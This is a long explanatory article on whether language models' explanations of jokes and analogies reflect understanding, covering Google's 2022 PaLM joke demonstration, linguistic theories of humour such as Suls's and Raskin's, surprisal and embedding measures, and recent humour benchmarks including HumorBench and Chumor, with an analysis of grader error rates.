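# What AI explanations of jokes and analogies show about understanding

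## The question and the 2022 demonstration that raised it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain why a joke is funny and solve analogies such as "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" People disagree about whether these abilities show understanding. Some take a good explanation as a sign that the model has grasped what the joke means and what its teller intended. Others think the explanation is good only because it resembles the many explanations in the model's training text. Researchers have run many experiments on the question since 2022, when jokes became a common example in the debate.

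The demonstration used PaLM (Pathways Language Model), which Google announced on 4 April 2022. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. It was trained on web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code. In the announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote that the model could give good explanations of "novel jokes not found on the web". They thought this remarkable because a joke can require several steps of inference, knowledge of the world and a fine sense of language at once.

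The researchers gave PaLM a short text that opened by promising to explain some jokes, followed by two jokes with their explanations. The first joke was "The problem with kleptomaniacs is that they always take things literally." Its explanation was that a person who takes things literally misses social cues, while a kleptomaniac literally takes things. The second recommended borrowing money from pessimists because they never expect it back. A new joke followed, and PaLM had to continue the text. Google's researchers had written the test jokes themselves. They conceded, in a passage quoted by The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022), that these jokes shared "abstract premises" with existing ones, such as wordplay and reversed expectations.

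One of PaLM's answers explained a joke in which someone tries 10,000 random restarts of a neural network, is accused of overfitting, and concludes that "no good seed goes unpunished". A seed is a number that fixes the random starting point of a training run. Anyone who tries thousands of seeds and keeps the best result has probably kept a lucky one that will not hold up on new data, which is what overfitting means here. PaLM's answer called the joke a pun, said what a neural network and a seed are, and gave the proverb as "no good deed goes unpunished". Supplying the proverb is the impressive step, because the word "deed" appears nowhere in the joke. In the usual terms for puns, "seed" is the pun word and "deed" is the alternative word, which the pun brings to mind without stating.

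The rest of PaLM's answer is weaker. It confusedly defines a good seed as one that makes for a good random number generator, and it doesn't explain why this good seed led to punishment. It includes both senses of the pun but omits the link to overfitting, without which the pun has no point.

Google's announcement highlighted a different joke. Tech Brew's *Google debuts a 540 billion parameter language model* (2022) explained that the punch line depends on "pod" meaning both a group of whales and a group of Google's TPU computer chips.

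Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in language processing, wrote in his newsletter issue *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP* that the joke explanations impressed him more than PaLM's other results, and that he would not have expected models of the day to manage them. He added that anecdotes do not show that a task is solved and that the field might need better tests. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer and 2018 Turing Award winner, told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that PaLM's ability to explain why a joke was funny "shocked" him, and that it helped persuade him that digital intelligence might be a better kind than human intelligence.

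### The same prompts on GPT-3

Soon after the PaLM paper appeared, one reader gave GPT-3 the same two worked examples and six of the same test jokes, and posted the results online. To avoid cherry-picking, the reader promised in advance to publish the first answer to each joke, whatever its quality.

GPT-3 did reasonably well on a joke about losing an evening to a new language model, which it explained as a joke about procrastination. It partly explained another, in which the speaker moves a flight to avoid a stepfather's poetry reading, but added a stock story about mothers and daughters. It did badly on the other four. For the seed joke, it explained how neural networks learn and missed the pun. Another joke describes a couple who get excited by food, doorbells and people they saw five hours ago. PaLM identified that the joke is about dogs, while GPT-3 wrote about personality types and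 a pessimist "who always assumes the worst", a phrase that comes almost word for word from the worked example about lending money.

In the last joke in the set, the difference between a zebra and an umbrella is that one is a striped animal and the other keeps off the rain. PaLM identified this as an anti-joke, which is funny because it has no punch line. GPT-3 at first returned nothing. When the reader added "Explanation:" to the prompt, GPT-3 described the joke as a play on words, on the grounds that zebras and umbrellas both protect you.

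The remaining failure is harder to interpret. In the joke, a speaker who isn't afraid of *War and Peace* recalls having to review "the CL" for an intern's whole project. CL is Google's shorthand for a changelist, a batch of code changes that a colleague checks. GPT-3 guessed "cover letter" and concluded that the project was small, which is the opposite of the joke's point. A human commenter on the post did not know the abbreviation either. An explanation can fail because the model lacks a fact, and we learn little from such a failure about how the model handles jokes.

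PaLM's six good answers may not show how often it can explain a joke. According to commenters who went back to the paper, the PaLM team wrote the worked examples before testing anything and never revised them in light of the outputs. PaLM also always took the most probable next word, so the team could not have generated many answers to each joke and printed the best. The commenters could not determine whether the team had tried other test jokes and dropped them. If it had, the printed answers give no success rate, and the comparison with GPT-3 is skewed because the jokes were chosen for PaLM's good answers. Even then, both models saw the same two worked examples and only PaLM got most of the jokes right, so the examples alone did not supply the answers.

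### What a language model is

*Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *large* language model is a neural network, a web of small computing units, with billions of parameters or more.

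Training begins with billions of tokens of ordinary text. The network predicts each token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin call this stage pretraining, and models learn a surprising amount from it. Predicting the end of a sentence about roses, dahlias and peonies rewards a model for registering that all three are flowers. Similarly, text in which people tell jokes and then explain them rewards a model for whatever helps it predict the explanation. That might be a general method for finding double meanings or a large stock of phrases that tend to follow puns, and pretraining rewards either one if it leads to the right prediction.

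PaLM's prompt, the text it had to continue, included two worked examples, which makes it a few-shot prompt. The examples don't change the model's parameters. They seem mostly to indicate the kind of task and the format, and Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers can improve results. So whatever let PaLM explain the seed joke was already in the model before it received the prompt.

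Developers now add further training stages, in which a model learns to follow instructions, give answers people prefer, and reason through problems whose answers a program can check. PaLM and GPT-3 are old by the standards of late 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits newer "reasoning systems", which work through intermediate steps before answering, with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. In August, Jurafsky and Martin reported that Claude Opus 5 "found a lot" of errors when asked to check eight chapters of their textbook.

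### Looking at answers and looking inside

One way to go beyond anecdotes is to build a benchmark, a large set of test items on which a model's answers are scored. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, built an early humour benchmark from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest. In their 2023 update, judges comparing pairs of explanations preferred those of GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, to GPT-3's in 93% of cases, and human explanations to GPT-4's in 68%. A benchmark measures how often a model does well, which PaLM's showcase of examples did not, but it can still mislead, for instance if the test items were in the model's training text.

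A deeper limit is that a program can give correct answers by using a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the right answer without being what makes it right. Mueller (2026), in the Boston University lecture *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, gives the example of a toy program that judges whether a review is favourable. It correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative, but it works from a word list in which "great" means positive, "hate" means negative, and so on. It would therefore also label "The movie was not great" positive. Testing it on more easy reviews, however many, would not expose the shortcut.

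The other way is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for many sentences, some with a pun and some without, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry some information that correlates with the presence of a pun. This does not show that the model uses that information when it writes an explanation. To show that it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

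### Two readings and what each predicts

Jurafsky and Martin caution that "understand" and "intend" suggest a kind of agency that language models do not have. A narrow definition of understanding avoids most of this problem. A model understands a joke or an analogy in this sense if it uses the relation that makes an answer correct, so that its answer changes when the relation changes and stays the same when only surface details change. Pattern matching means producing an answer because it resembles familiar text, without using that relation. Some philosophers require more for understanding, but the narrow definition is useful because understanding and pattern matching then lead to different predictions.

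The kleptomaniac joke works because "take things" can mean interpret them or steal them, and because kleptomaniacs steal. Changing "kleptomaniacs" to "librarians" removes the joke but keeps almost every word. A model that uses the relation between kleptomaniacs and the double meaning should drop theft from its explanation and indicate that the line no longer has a second meaning. A pattern matcher should give much the same explanation as before, because the sentence still resembles the joke. These opposite predictions make this the most informative of the tests. However, a request to explain a joke presupposes that there is one, and a model heavily trained to follow instructions may supply an explanation for that reason alone. PaLM's six jokes included no such swap. The closest is the zebra riddle, which has no wordplay, and there PaLM passed while GPT-3 invented some.

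Changing only the wording reverses the expectations. "People with kleptomania have one failing, which is that they take everything literally" is clumsier, but it keeps the double meaning. A model that understands the joke should explain it as before, while one that matches patterns should have trouble once the familiar wording is gone. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of harmful jokes, summarises earlier research as finding that models rely on memorised patterns and that small changes of wording can break their apparent grasp of a joke. The studies it cites for this date from 2023 to 2025, so they describe models that have since been replaced.

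Google rested its claim on wholly new jokes. If a model understands jokes, it should explain a new one about as well as an old one of the same difficulty, provided it knows the facts involved. If it is matching patterns, its explanations should get worse as the jokes get less familiar. The difficulty is deciding how unfamiliar a joke is. PaLM's test jokes were new word for word, but changing one letter of a proverb is a very old way to make a joke, and a pattern matcher with a big enough stock of puns should be able to explain the result. PaLM's success on such jokes is therefore evidence against the crudest version of pattern matching, the retrieval of a stored explanation, but not against subtler versions.

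A model can also rely partly on the relation in a joke and partly on likeness. PaLM's answer to the seed joke seems to mix a proverb recalled from familiar text with a correct match between "seed" and "deed", but it doesn't give the reason for the punishment. The balance may also shift with the kind of joke. *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, an article in the University of Bern's uniaktuell, reports that models already recognise rule-bound humour such as knock-knock jokes fairly well, but go wrong more often where a joke depends on cultural codes, mixed emotions, or who it is meant for and who it is about. Recognising a joke is easier to score than explaining one, and the two abilities need not go together. But if explanation is similarly uneven, a model could use the relation in a sound-alike pun, where the same trick recurs in thousands of jokes, and fall back on likeness for a joke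 about office politics. A single score for humour would hide that difference.

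## What a reader must work out to get a joke

To judge whether an explanation of a joke is right, wrong or half right, like PaLM's answer about the seed, we need to know what there is to explain. Most humour researchers start from incongruity, a mismatch between what the opening of a joke leads people to expect and what comes next. *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory* (Ritchie, 1999) cites a survey listing 24 authors who made this point, the earliest in 1759. A mismatch can be merely confusing, so many theorists add a resolution, a second reading under which the mismatch makes sense.

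### Suls's two stages

In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls turned the idea into a procedure precise enough that researchers have since trained a language model on traces of it. In his account, the reader takes in the setting, forms a picture of the story and predicts what comes next. If the next piece of text fits, the reader adds it to the picture and predicts again. The reader doesn't laugh if the ending fits the prediction. If it conflicts, the reader is surprised and looks for what Suls called a cognitive rule, "a logical proposition, a definition, or a fact of experience", that makes the ending follow from the rest. The reader laughs on finding the rule and is otherwise left puzzled.

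The standard example in this field is a joke that the linguist Victor Raskin analysed at length in 1985. A patient asks, in a bronchial whisper, whether the doctor is at home. "No," the doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back. "Come right in."

On Suls's account, the reader first pictures a sick man calling on his doctor. Once the wife has said no, the reader expects her to tell him when to return. "Come right in" conflicts with this, and because it is the last line, the reader looks for a rule that makes sense of it. The reader knows from experience that a married woman who is having an affair wants her lover to visit when her husband is out. This explains why the wife invites the man in after saying no, and why she whispers.

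Suls doesn't require any part of the text to be ambiguous. In another of his examples, Fat Ethel orders a whole fruit cake, and the waitress asks whether to cut it into four or eight pieces. "Four," says Ethel. "I'm on a diet." No word here has a double meaning. The rule is that fewer pieces make a smaller meal, which is false but close to something true.

Ritchie distinguishes this model from one he calls surprise disambiguation, in which the set-up has two readings, one much more obvious than the other. The punch line conflicts with the obvious reading and fits the hidden one. He also doubts that readers make predictions as specific as Suls supposed. In one joke, a man acquitted of armed robbery asks, "does that mean I can keep the money?" Suls thought the reader expects him to ask whether he can go, but Ritchie sees no evidence that people expect that question over any other remark, such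 as "Thank you". The punch line may surprise readers because it makes no sense coming from an innocent man, whatever they had predicted.

### Raskin's opposed scripts

Raskin described the two readings as scripts. A script is a bundle of knowledge about a kind of situation, such as what people do and say when they visit a doctor. *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour* (Krikmann, 2006) reports that Raskin set two conditions for a text to carry a joke. The text must be fully or partly compatible with two different scripts, and those scripts must be opposed. Scripts count as opposed, even if they are not dictionary opposites, when the joke sets a real situation against an unreal one. The contrast is often one that matters to people, such as good and bad, life and death, or decent and obscene.

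The doctor joke fits two scripts, visiting a doctor and visiting a lover. The whispering fits both, because bronchitis explains it in the first and secrecy in the second. The invitation prompts the reader to switch from the first script to the second.

Raskin tried to derive this switch mechanically. He took the dictionary senses of every word in the joke and applied rules for combining them into sentence meanings. The rules lead to the question of why the wife wants the patient to come in, but the only answer they produce on their own is that she hasn't understood that he came to see the doctor. Krikmann points out that the rules don't cover the leap from there to the lover. The reader makes that leap by trial and error, using general knowledge about marriages and affairs. This is the hardest step in the joke, and neither Raskin's rules nor Suls's flow chart explains how readers do it.

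Raskin also treated joking as a kind of talk in which the speaker is exempt from the usual duty to be informative and sincere. A listener who isn't expecting a joke first tries to take a remark as sincere, then considers whether it is a joke, a lie or nonsense. Getting a joke therefore depends partly on judging what the teller intends.

### The general theory of verbal humour

In 1991 Raskin and Salvatore Attardo, another linguist, extended the script theory into a general theory of verbal humour. They wanted to account for the fact that some jokes seem like versions of one another. Attardo (2017), in *Humor in Language*, lists six choices behind every joke, from the most abstract to the most concrete. For the doctor joke they come out roughly as follows:

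- **Script opposition:** a medical visit against a lover's visit.
- **Logical mechanism:** the device that links the scripts. Here the word "bronchial" misleads the reader about what whispering means in this scene.
- **Situation:** a conversation at the doctor's door.
- **Target:** the absent husband, if the joke has one.
- **Narrative strategy:** a question and an answer.
- **Language:** the exact words.

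If the order is right, two jokes that differ only in wording should seem very alike, and two that differ in script opposition should seem least alike. Willibald Ruch and colleagues tested this on 534 people in 1993. Attardo cites the study as support for the ordering, but Krikmann reports that the three most concrete choices came out in the predicted order and the three most abstract did not. Jokes with different logical mechanisms seemed more alike than predicted. One of several explanations Ruch and colleagues offered was that the logical mechanism is an artefact of the theory and should be dropped. Raskin has recalled that 70 questions he added to a 10,000-person experiment at Purdue University confirmed the theory.

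Attardo (1997), in *The Semantic-Foundations of Cognitive Theories of Humor*, matches incongruity to script opposition and resolution to the logical mechanism. The logical mechanism, which the theory describes least well, is therefore the part of a joke that an explanation most needs to get right. *A test case for the SSTH-GTVH theories of humor* gives an example of a joke whose script analysis misses the mechanism it shares with a large family of other jokes.

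*A general mechanism of humor* (Martínez, 2023) proposes a more abstract account of how two scripts overlap. It borrows the idea of slippage from Douglas Hofstadter's work on analogy. Slippage happens when context pushes one concept to give way to a related one. In the doctor joke, a sick man's whisper slips into a lover's whisper. Solving an analogy also requires seeing that something in one situation corresponds to something in another, so jokes and analogies may draw on the same ability.

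### Rival theories and a missing ingredient

Two older theories explain humour differently. According to the superiority theory, people laugh because they feel superior to someone else or to their former selves. Thomas Hobbes called this feeling "sudden glory" in 1651. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes two counterexamples that Francis Hutcheson gave in the next century. A gentleman who sees beggars from his coach feels better off than they are but isn't amused. Readers laugh at a poem that compares the reddening dawn to a boiling lobster, though it gives them nobody to look down on.

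According to the relief theory, laughter releases nervous energy. Sigmund Freud thought a sexual joke releases the energy people normally use to repress sexual thoughts. Almost no philosopher or psychologist defends the relief theory today, partly because many jokes stir up no emotion to release.

Either theory could still help explain why the doctor joke is funny, since listeners may enjoy the husband's humiliation or the mention of adultery. But they can't enjoy either until they have worked out that the wife takes her visitor for a lover, or would like him to be one. Both theories try to explain why a joke pleases people who have already got it.

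A more serious objection is that people resolve incongruities all the time without laughing. Suppose a man says he is off to the bank, his friend brings a chequebook, and they arrive at a river. The friend is surprised and works out the other meaning of "bank", but nobody has made a joke. Ritchie concedes that nearly every step in surprise disambiguation fits a simple misunderstanding equally well. *Tales of the unexpected* finds the same process in scientific discovery and in thought experiments. Oring (2019), in *Oppositions, overlaps, and ontologies*, objects that script opposition and overlap are poorly defined and not enough to identify a joke.

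Attardo defends the theory by stressing that it predicts whether a text has the potential to be funny, so one listener's failure to laugh doesn't refute it. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem of the river bank. Raskin's requirement that the scripts be opposed does, because a riverside and a cash desk aren't opposed in any way that matters to people. But the theory then depends entirely on what counts as "opposed", and Aharoni argues that the concept of scripts adds nothing to older descriptions of two incompatible ways of thinking.

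Another reply is that jokes have only a mock resolution. Nobody believes Ethel's reasoning about the cake, whereas the friend at the river and the scientist in the laboratory have found out something true. This works for Ethel and for most puns, but less well for the doctor joke, where the second reading is a sensible account of the wife's behaviour. The novelist Arthur Koestler, who in 1964 traced humour, discovery and art to one mental operation, thought that the outcome depends on the situation and on the person's emotions, memories and values. Nobody has yet stated a sufficient condition for humour. An explanation of a joke doesn't need one, because it only has to identify the two readings and how they connect.

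### The parts of a pun

Puns are the easiest jokes to analyze, because a word links their readings. A pun has a pun word, an alternative word and a sense for each. In a same-spelling pun, the two words are identical and only their senses differ. A sound-alike pun leaves out the alternative word, as the seed joke leaves out "deed".

Krikmann quotes an old same-spelling pun: "Do you believe in clubs for young people?" "Only when kindness fails." *Jokes Aside* (De Ponte, 2026) gives a sound-alike example, in which a glazier sent to a hospital room to look at a cracked window tells a patient in a body cast, "I've come to feel your pane."

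| | Clubs | Glazier |
|---|---|---|
| Pun word | clubs | pane |
| Its sense | social groups | a sheet of window glass |
| Alternative word | clubs | pain |
| Its sense | heavy sticks | physical suffering |
| Support for the pun word's sense | "for young people" | the glazier, the cracked window |
| Support for the alternative sense | "Only when kindness fails" | the hospital, the body cast, "feel your" |

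The last two rows matter as much as the others because most common English words have several senses, and a sense counts towards the joke only if something else in the text fits it. A club can also be a playing card or a sandwich, but nothing else in this joke fits those senses, so neither belongs in an explanation of it.

The jokes also differ in where the switch happens. Attardo calls the element that carries both senses the connector and the element that forces the change of reading the disjunctor. In the first joke the connector is "clubs" and the disjunctor is the whole reply, so the listener has to reinterpret the question. In the glazier's line the final word is both connector and disjunctor.

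People don't always reach the two readings in the same order. In one children's riddle, a cookie cries because its mother had been "a wafer" so long. Ritchie recounts that one psychologist assumed listeners think of the biscuit first and then hear "away for", but an informal study found that most people hear "away for" first. Someone marking explanations of this riddle should look for both readings, in either order.

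### What a complete explanation has to state

Putting these accounts together, a complete explanation of a joke states:

1. **The expected reading:** what the set-up leads most people to assume.
2. **The clash:** which word or line fails to fit that reading.
3. **The second reading:** the one under which the word or line does fit. For a pun, this means the pun word, the alternative word and the sense of each.
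4. **The link:** what the readings share, such as a sound or a whisper, and any fact or piece of mock logic that the second reading needs.
5. **The contrast:** what sets the readings against each other, such as illness and adultery, or youth work and beatings.

The link is the easiest item to leave out without anyone noticing. For example, PaLM's answer to the seed joke explained the wordplay but not the link to overfitting.

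The contrast has the weakest theoretical support. Ritchie gives the riddle "Why do birds fly south in winter? It's too far to walk." The question can mean "why south?" or "why fly?" These readings are different but not opposed, so a marker shouldn't fault an explanation of the riddle for leaving out a contrast.

Some texts have no second reading. A good explanation of the riddle about the zebra and the umbrella is that the listener expects a clever answer, and this expectation clashes with the actual answer, which is merely true. An explanation that adds a pun, as GPT-3's did, is wrong.

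### Measuring surprise with a language model

If incongruity is a mismatch with expectation, a program that predicts text ought to be able to measure it. Xie, Li and Pu (2020), in *Uncertainty and Surprisal Jointly Deliver the Punchline*, tried this with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. They fed the model a set-up x followed by a punch line y of n tokens. Write vᵢ(w) for the probability that the model gives to each token w in its vocabulary at position i of the punch line, and yᵢ for the token that actually stands there. The two measures are:

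Uncertainty: U(x, y) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_w vᵢ(w) log vᵢ(w)

Surprisal: S(x, y) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log vᵢ(yᵢ)

Surprisal is high when the model gave low probability to the words that came next. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 0.44 contributes about 0.8, and a word with a probability of 0.001 contributes about 6.9. Uncertainty is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words, regardless of which one comes next. Xie and colleagues expected jokes to have high surprisal because a punch line violates expectations, and high uncertainty because a set-up with two scripts can continue in more ways.

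They tested this on 1,526 two-sentence jokes and as many sentence pairs from texts that weren't jokes. A simple classifier told them apart 57.4% of the time using only the uncertainty score, 55.7% using only surprisal, and 58.3% using both, against about 50% for guessing. Jokes tended to score higher, as the theory predicted, but the effect was weak. Most of what distinguished the jokes in this collection was their vocabulary, since a classifier that used only the general meanings of the words reached 82.3%, and adding both measures raised it to just 83.7%.

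The modest result is not surprising, because the formulas cover only half of the theory. A punch line made of random words would have very high surprisal but no resolution, and some good punch lines consist of ordinary words. "Come right in" is a common thing to say at a door, and it is odd only to someone who has noticed that the doctor is out. The scores also depend on the model used, since a punch line's surprisal may be low if the joke was in the model's training data.

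### Measuring the distance between readings

Other researchers have measured how far apart the two readings are. Giora (1991) builds on experiments by Göran Nerhardt, who found that things were funnier the further they were from what people expected. In August 2026 De Ponte tested a modern version of this idea using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

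His starting point was a joke template: "I like my ice like I like my dreams, crushed." He computed four scores for each joke. The first three take their names from terms in Ritchie's paper, and the fourth is De Ponte's own:

- **Obviousness:** how similar "ice" is to "crushed".
- **Compatibility:** how similar "dreams" is to "crushed".
- **Comparison:** how similar crushed ice is to crushed dreams. A good joke should score low here.
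- **Symmetry:** the gap between obviousness and compatibility, which should be small if both readings work equally well.

He then trained several standard classifiers to use these scores to predict how funny people had found each joke. On 521 jokes of this template, the best one put 57.1% in the right rating class. An earlier team had reached 61.5% in 2019 using little more than word counts and a dictionary. De Ponte adapted the scores to two other collections and got 51.1% on 1,895 puns and 41.8% on 263 jokes from Reddit. Always guessing the most common class would have been right for about 40% of the Reddit jokes. When he used the scores to predict exact ratings, the results were no better than guessing the average every time.

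The highest-rated jokes had symmetry scores near zero, which De Ponte takes as a sign that balance between the readings is necessary but not sufficient for a very funny joke. The evidence is thin. Only 14 of the Reddit jokes fall in the top two classes, and a small group will usually show a narrower range of scores than a large one, even if balance has no effect on how funny a joke is.

The failure is weak evidence against incongruity-resolution theory as an account of what people must work out. Every item in these collections was already a joke or an attempt at one, and the theory was meant to separate jokes from other texts, not to rank jokes. Ratings also change with things that don't affect the two readings. PsyPost's *Comedy is funnier when it is easier to process* describes four experiments by Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz on one of these, how easily the audience can take in the material.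 Reddit votes depend on what the site's users happened to see and like.

Some of the scores also didn't measure what their names suggest. For the glazier's pun, obviousness was the similarity between the word "pane" and a sentence, written by an OpenAI model, about a glazier installing a pane in a window. That indicates whether the sentence is a typical use of the word, but not whether someone hearing the joke would think of glass before suffering. De Ponte also left out inappropriateness, the taboo or absurd quality that Ritchie listed as a possible source of humour, although many of the jokes were sexual.

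Still, these excuses do little to defend the theory. De Ponte hand-picked 22 same-spelling puns that needed no special cultural knowledge, which should have removed much of the noise, but the results barely improved. If defenders blame the measure whenever a measurement fails, no measurement can count against the theory. Oring points out that theorists promised decades ago that computers would use their ideas to distinguish jokes from other texts, and that this hasn't happened yet.

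A fairer test would compare each joke with a copy in which changing one word removes the joke. For example, "clubs" can be replaced with "groups" to give "Do you believe in groups for young people?" "Only when kindness fails." The topic and length stay the same, but nothing connects the question to a beating. A useful measure of incongruity and resolution would give the two versions clearly different scores.

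## How well models explain, rank and write jokes

Recent models are poor at guessing which line a person will find funniest. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on thousands of rounds from a party game in which the player picks the funniest of ten cards. The models matched the human player's pick in 13% to 18% of rounds, compared with the 10% expected from random picks. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had identified 87.5% of the points that researchers considered essential to explaining cartoon captions.

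These results come from different tasks, so they don't conflict. Fettach's models had to predict one person's taste, and people who get every joke in a set still disagree about which is funniest. o3 had to explain captions that readers and editors had already chosen as good. A model writing a joke has to find both readings itself. Of these tasks, explaining bears most directly on whether a model grasps a joke. The main explanation tests date from 2025, and developers have since replaced nearly all the models in them, so current models probably score higher.

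### Explaining cartoon captions

Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, built HumorBench from about 300 captioned cartoons. Some were finalists in *The New Yorker*'s caption contest and the rest came from the archive Cartoonstock.com. The model reads a description of the cartoon and has to explain the caption in under 200 words. For each caption, the researchers listed one to three facts, called elements, that any correct explanation has to include. GPT-4o then judges whether the explanation includes each element. A model's score is the share of the 499 elements that its explanations cover.

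One of the cartoons shows a man in a suit and flag pin giving a speech in a forest while a deer, a snake, a frog and some birds watch. The caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The joke has two elements, the cliché of calling politicians weasels and the double meaning of "weasel" as an animal and an insult. An explanation passes both if it points out that people call dishonest politicians weasels and that this one is speaking as if he were the animal. It fails both if it only describes a politician absurdly campaigning among animals.

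These elements cover the pun word and its two senses but not the audience that makes the animal sense fit, so a model could get full marks without mentioning why the speech takes place in a forest. The elements also overlap so much that most explanations will pass both or fail both, so the 499 elements amount to fewer than 499 separate tests. Because GPT-4o had instructions not to penalise extra detail, a model could also offer a wrong reading beside the right one and still pass.

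The researchers started with 655 elements. They had GPT-4o grade sample explanations ten times each, then rewrote or dropped the elements on which its grades kept changing. This made the grading more consistent, but it may have removed some of the subtler points, which are harder to grade.

After o3, the best models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, all at about 80%. Narad and colleagues also collected the 100 elements that models had missed most often. o3 scored highest on this hard subset, with 59.9%, and GPT-4o got 42.7%. A new model exactly as good as o3 would probably score higher, because some of the misses used to choose the subset were bad luck and the new model's own mistakes played no part in the selection.

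Some of the misses may also not reflect a lack of understanding. In one cartoon, a man sits contentedly on a giant egg while a woman says, "I don't know how to tell him it's not his." To pass, an explanation had to include the point that humans don't lay eggs, and 27% of the models passed. The others surely could have stated this fact and may have omitted it because it is so obvious. Other misses seem to be real failures to understand the joke. In another cartoon, an elf at a laptop tells two colleagues that a message from Santa "goes way, way beyond jolly", and no model explained that Santa is a boss making an inappropriate advance on an employee.

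### How far to trust the grader

Narad and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grading against 300 judgments by human experts and found it agreed with 92% of them. Its false positive rate was 14.8% and its false negative rate 6.5%. Because it was more likely to pass a bad answer than to fail a good one, they concluded that HumorBench scores are an upper bound on how well models really do.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the effect of each error depends on how many answers it can apply to. Let t be the true share of elements that a model's explanations cover, p the chance that the grader passes an element that is missing, and f the chance that it fails an element that is there. The score s is then

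s = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)p, so t = (s − p) / (1 − f − p).

The formula only works if p is a share of the missing elements and f a share of the covered ones. The published figures fit this definition, since they give 92% agreement if the explanations covered about 246 of the 300 elements and missed about 54, and GPT-4o wrongly failed 16 of the covered elements and wrongly passed 8 of the missing ones. If the two rates were shares of all 300 verdicts, GPT-4o would have been wrong 21% of the time instead of 8%.

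For o3, the formula gives (0.875 − 0.148) / (1 − 0.065 − 0.148), or about 92%, so o3's published score is probably too low. The grader's total was also too low in the researchers' own check, where GPT-4o passed about 238 elements and the experts about 246. The grader's errors cancel out at a score of about 69%. Scores above that come out too low and scores below it too high, so o3's 59.9% on the hard subset becomes about 57% after correction.

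The correction is rough because the 6.5% is based on about 16 errors. o3's corrected score would be 90% if the real rate were 4%, and 97% if it were 10%. The experts also judged explanations by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than o3, and GPT-4o may make different mistakes when it grades o3. Still, a model that scores near 90% makes about as many errors as the grader does, so we can't learn much about the best models of late 2026 from HumorBench.

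### Four kinds of joke

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) covers 600 jokes rather than cartoon captions, with 150 of each of four types: same-spelling puns, sound-alike puns, and topical and non-topical jokes that were popular on Reddit. The topical jokes depend on news or celebrities, while the non-topical ones need only common knowledge. The jokes were old enough that the models had probably seen most of them in training, though rarely with explanations.

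Eight models explained every joke. They were the large and small versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and a distilled DeepSeek R1 (a Llama model trained to imitate R1). One of the researchers, who has degrees in linguistics, spent about 40 hours scoring the 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 each for accuracy and completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two students rescored 320 of the explanations and agreed with the main rater about 80% of the time on whether an explanation was good or poor.

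| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Models explain puns better than popular Reddit jokes | Held |
| They explain same-spelling puns better than sound-alike puns | Held |
| They explain non-topical jokes better than topical ones | Reported as held, but the gap is small |
| Large models do better than their small versions | Held for all four pairs |

Sound-alike puns are probably harder because models learn from written text, which shows only indirectly that "lint" sounds like "leant". When the models got these puns wrong, they often made something up.

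The evidence for the third hypothesis is weaker than the researchers suggest. They report that models explained topical jokes significantly less successfully than every other type. But in their regression, the odds of a good explanation are only about 6% lower for topical jokes than for non-topical ones, a gap too small to rely on with 1,200 explanations of each type. Model size mattered much more, with the odds of a good explanation about 5.5 times as high for a large model as for a small one.

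The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama explained a joke about Tide detergent better than the small versions did. In 2018 teenagers were daring each other to eat Tide's laundry pods, and the joke suggests that sales to these teenagers paid for the company's Super Bowl advertisement. All three full-size models recognised the reference. GPT-4o Mini explained that teenagers are "messy eaters", so sales of detergent rose. That reading accounts for the sales, but it isn't the one the joke depends on. The small versions of Gemini and Llama attributed the humour to absurdity.

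All the models scored lower for completeness than for accuracy, so they left things out more often than they got things wrong. PaLM's 2022 explanation of the seed joke was also incomplete. HumorBench tests for specific facts, so it would catch many such omissions but few invented details, while the Sheffield scoring penalises both.

### Chinese jokes

*Chumor 2.0* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) collected jokes from Ruo Zhi Ba, a Chinese forum known for wordplay and mock logic. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4 Turbo, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote explanations, and five native speakers voted on whether each one fully explained its joke. They accepted about 44% of roughly 3,300 explanations.

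In the main test, ten models read a joke with one of these explanations and judged whether it was complete. ERNIE 4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 60.3% accuracy. Three native speakers who hadn't worked on the project averaged 78.3% on a sample of 200. A program that rejected every explanation would be right about 56% of the time, which makes it a stricter baseline than the 50% from random guessing that He and colleagues use. The best models beat it by only about four percentage points. The native speakers also fell well short of 100%, which suggests that "fully explains" is a vague standard.

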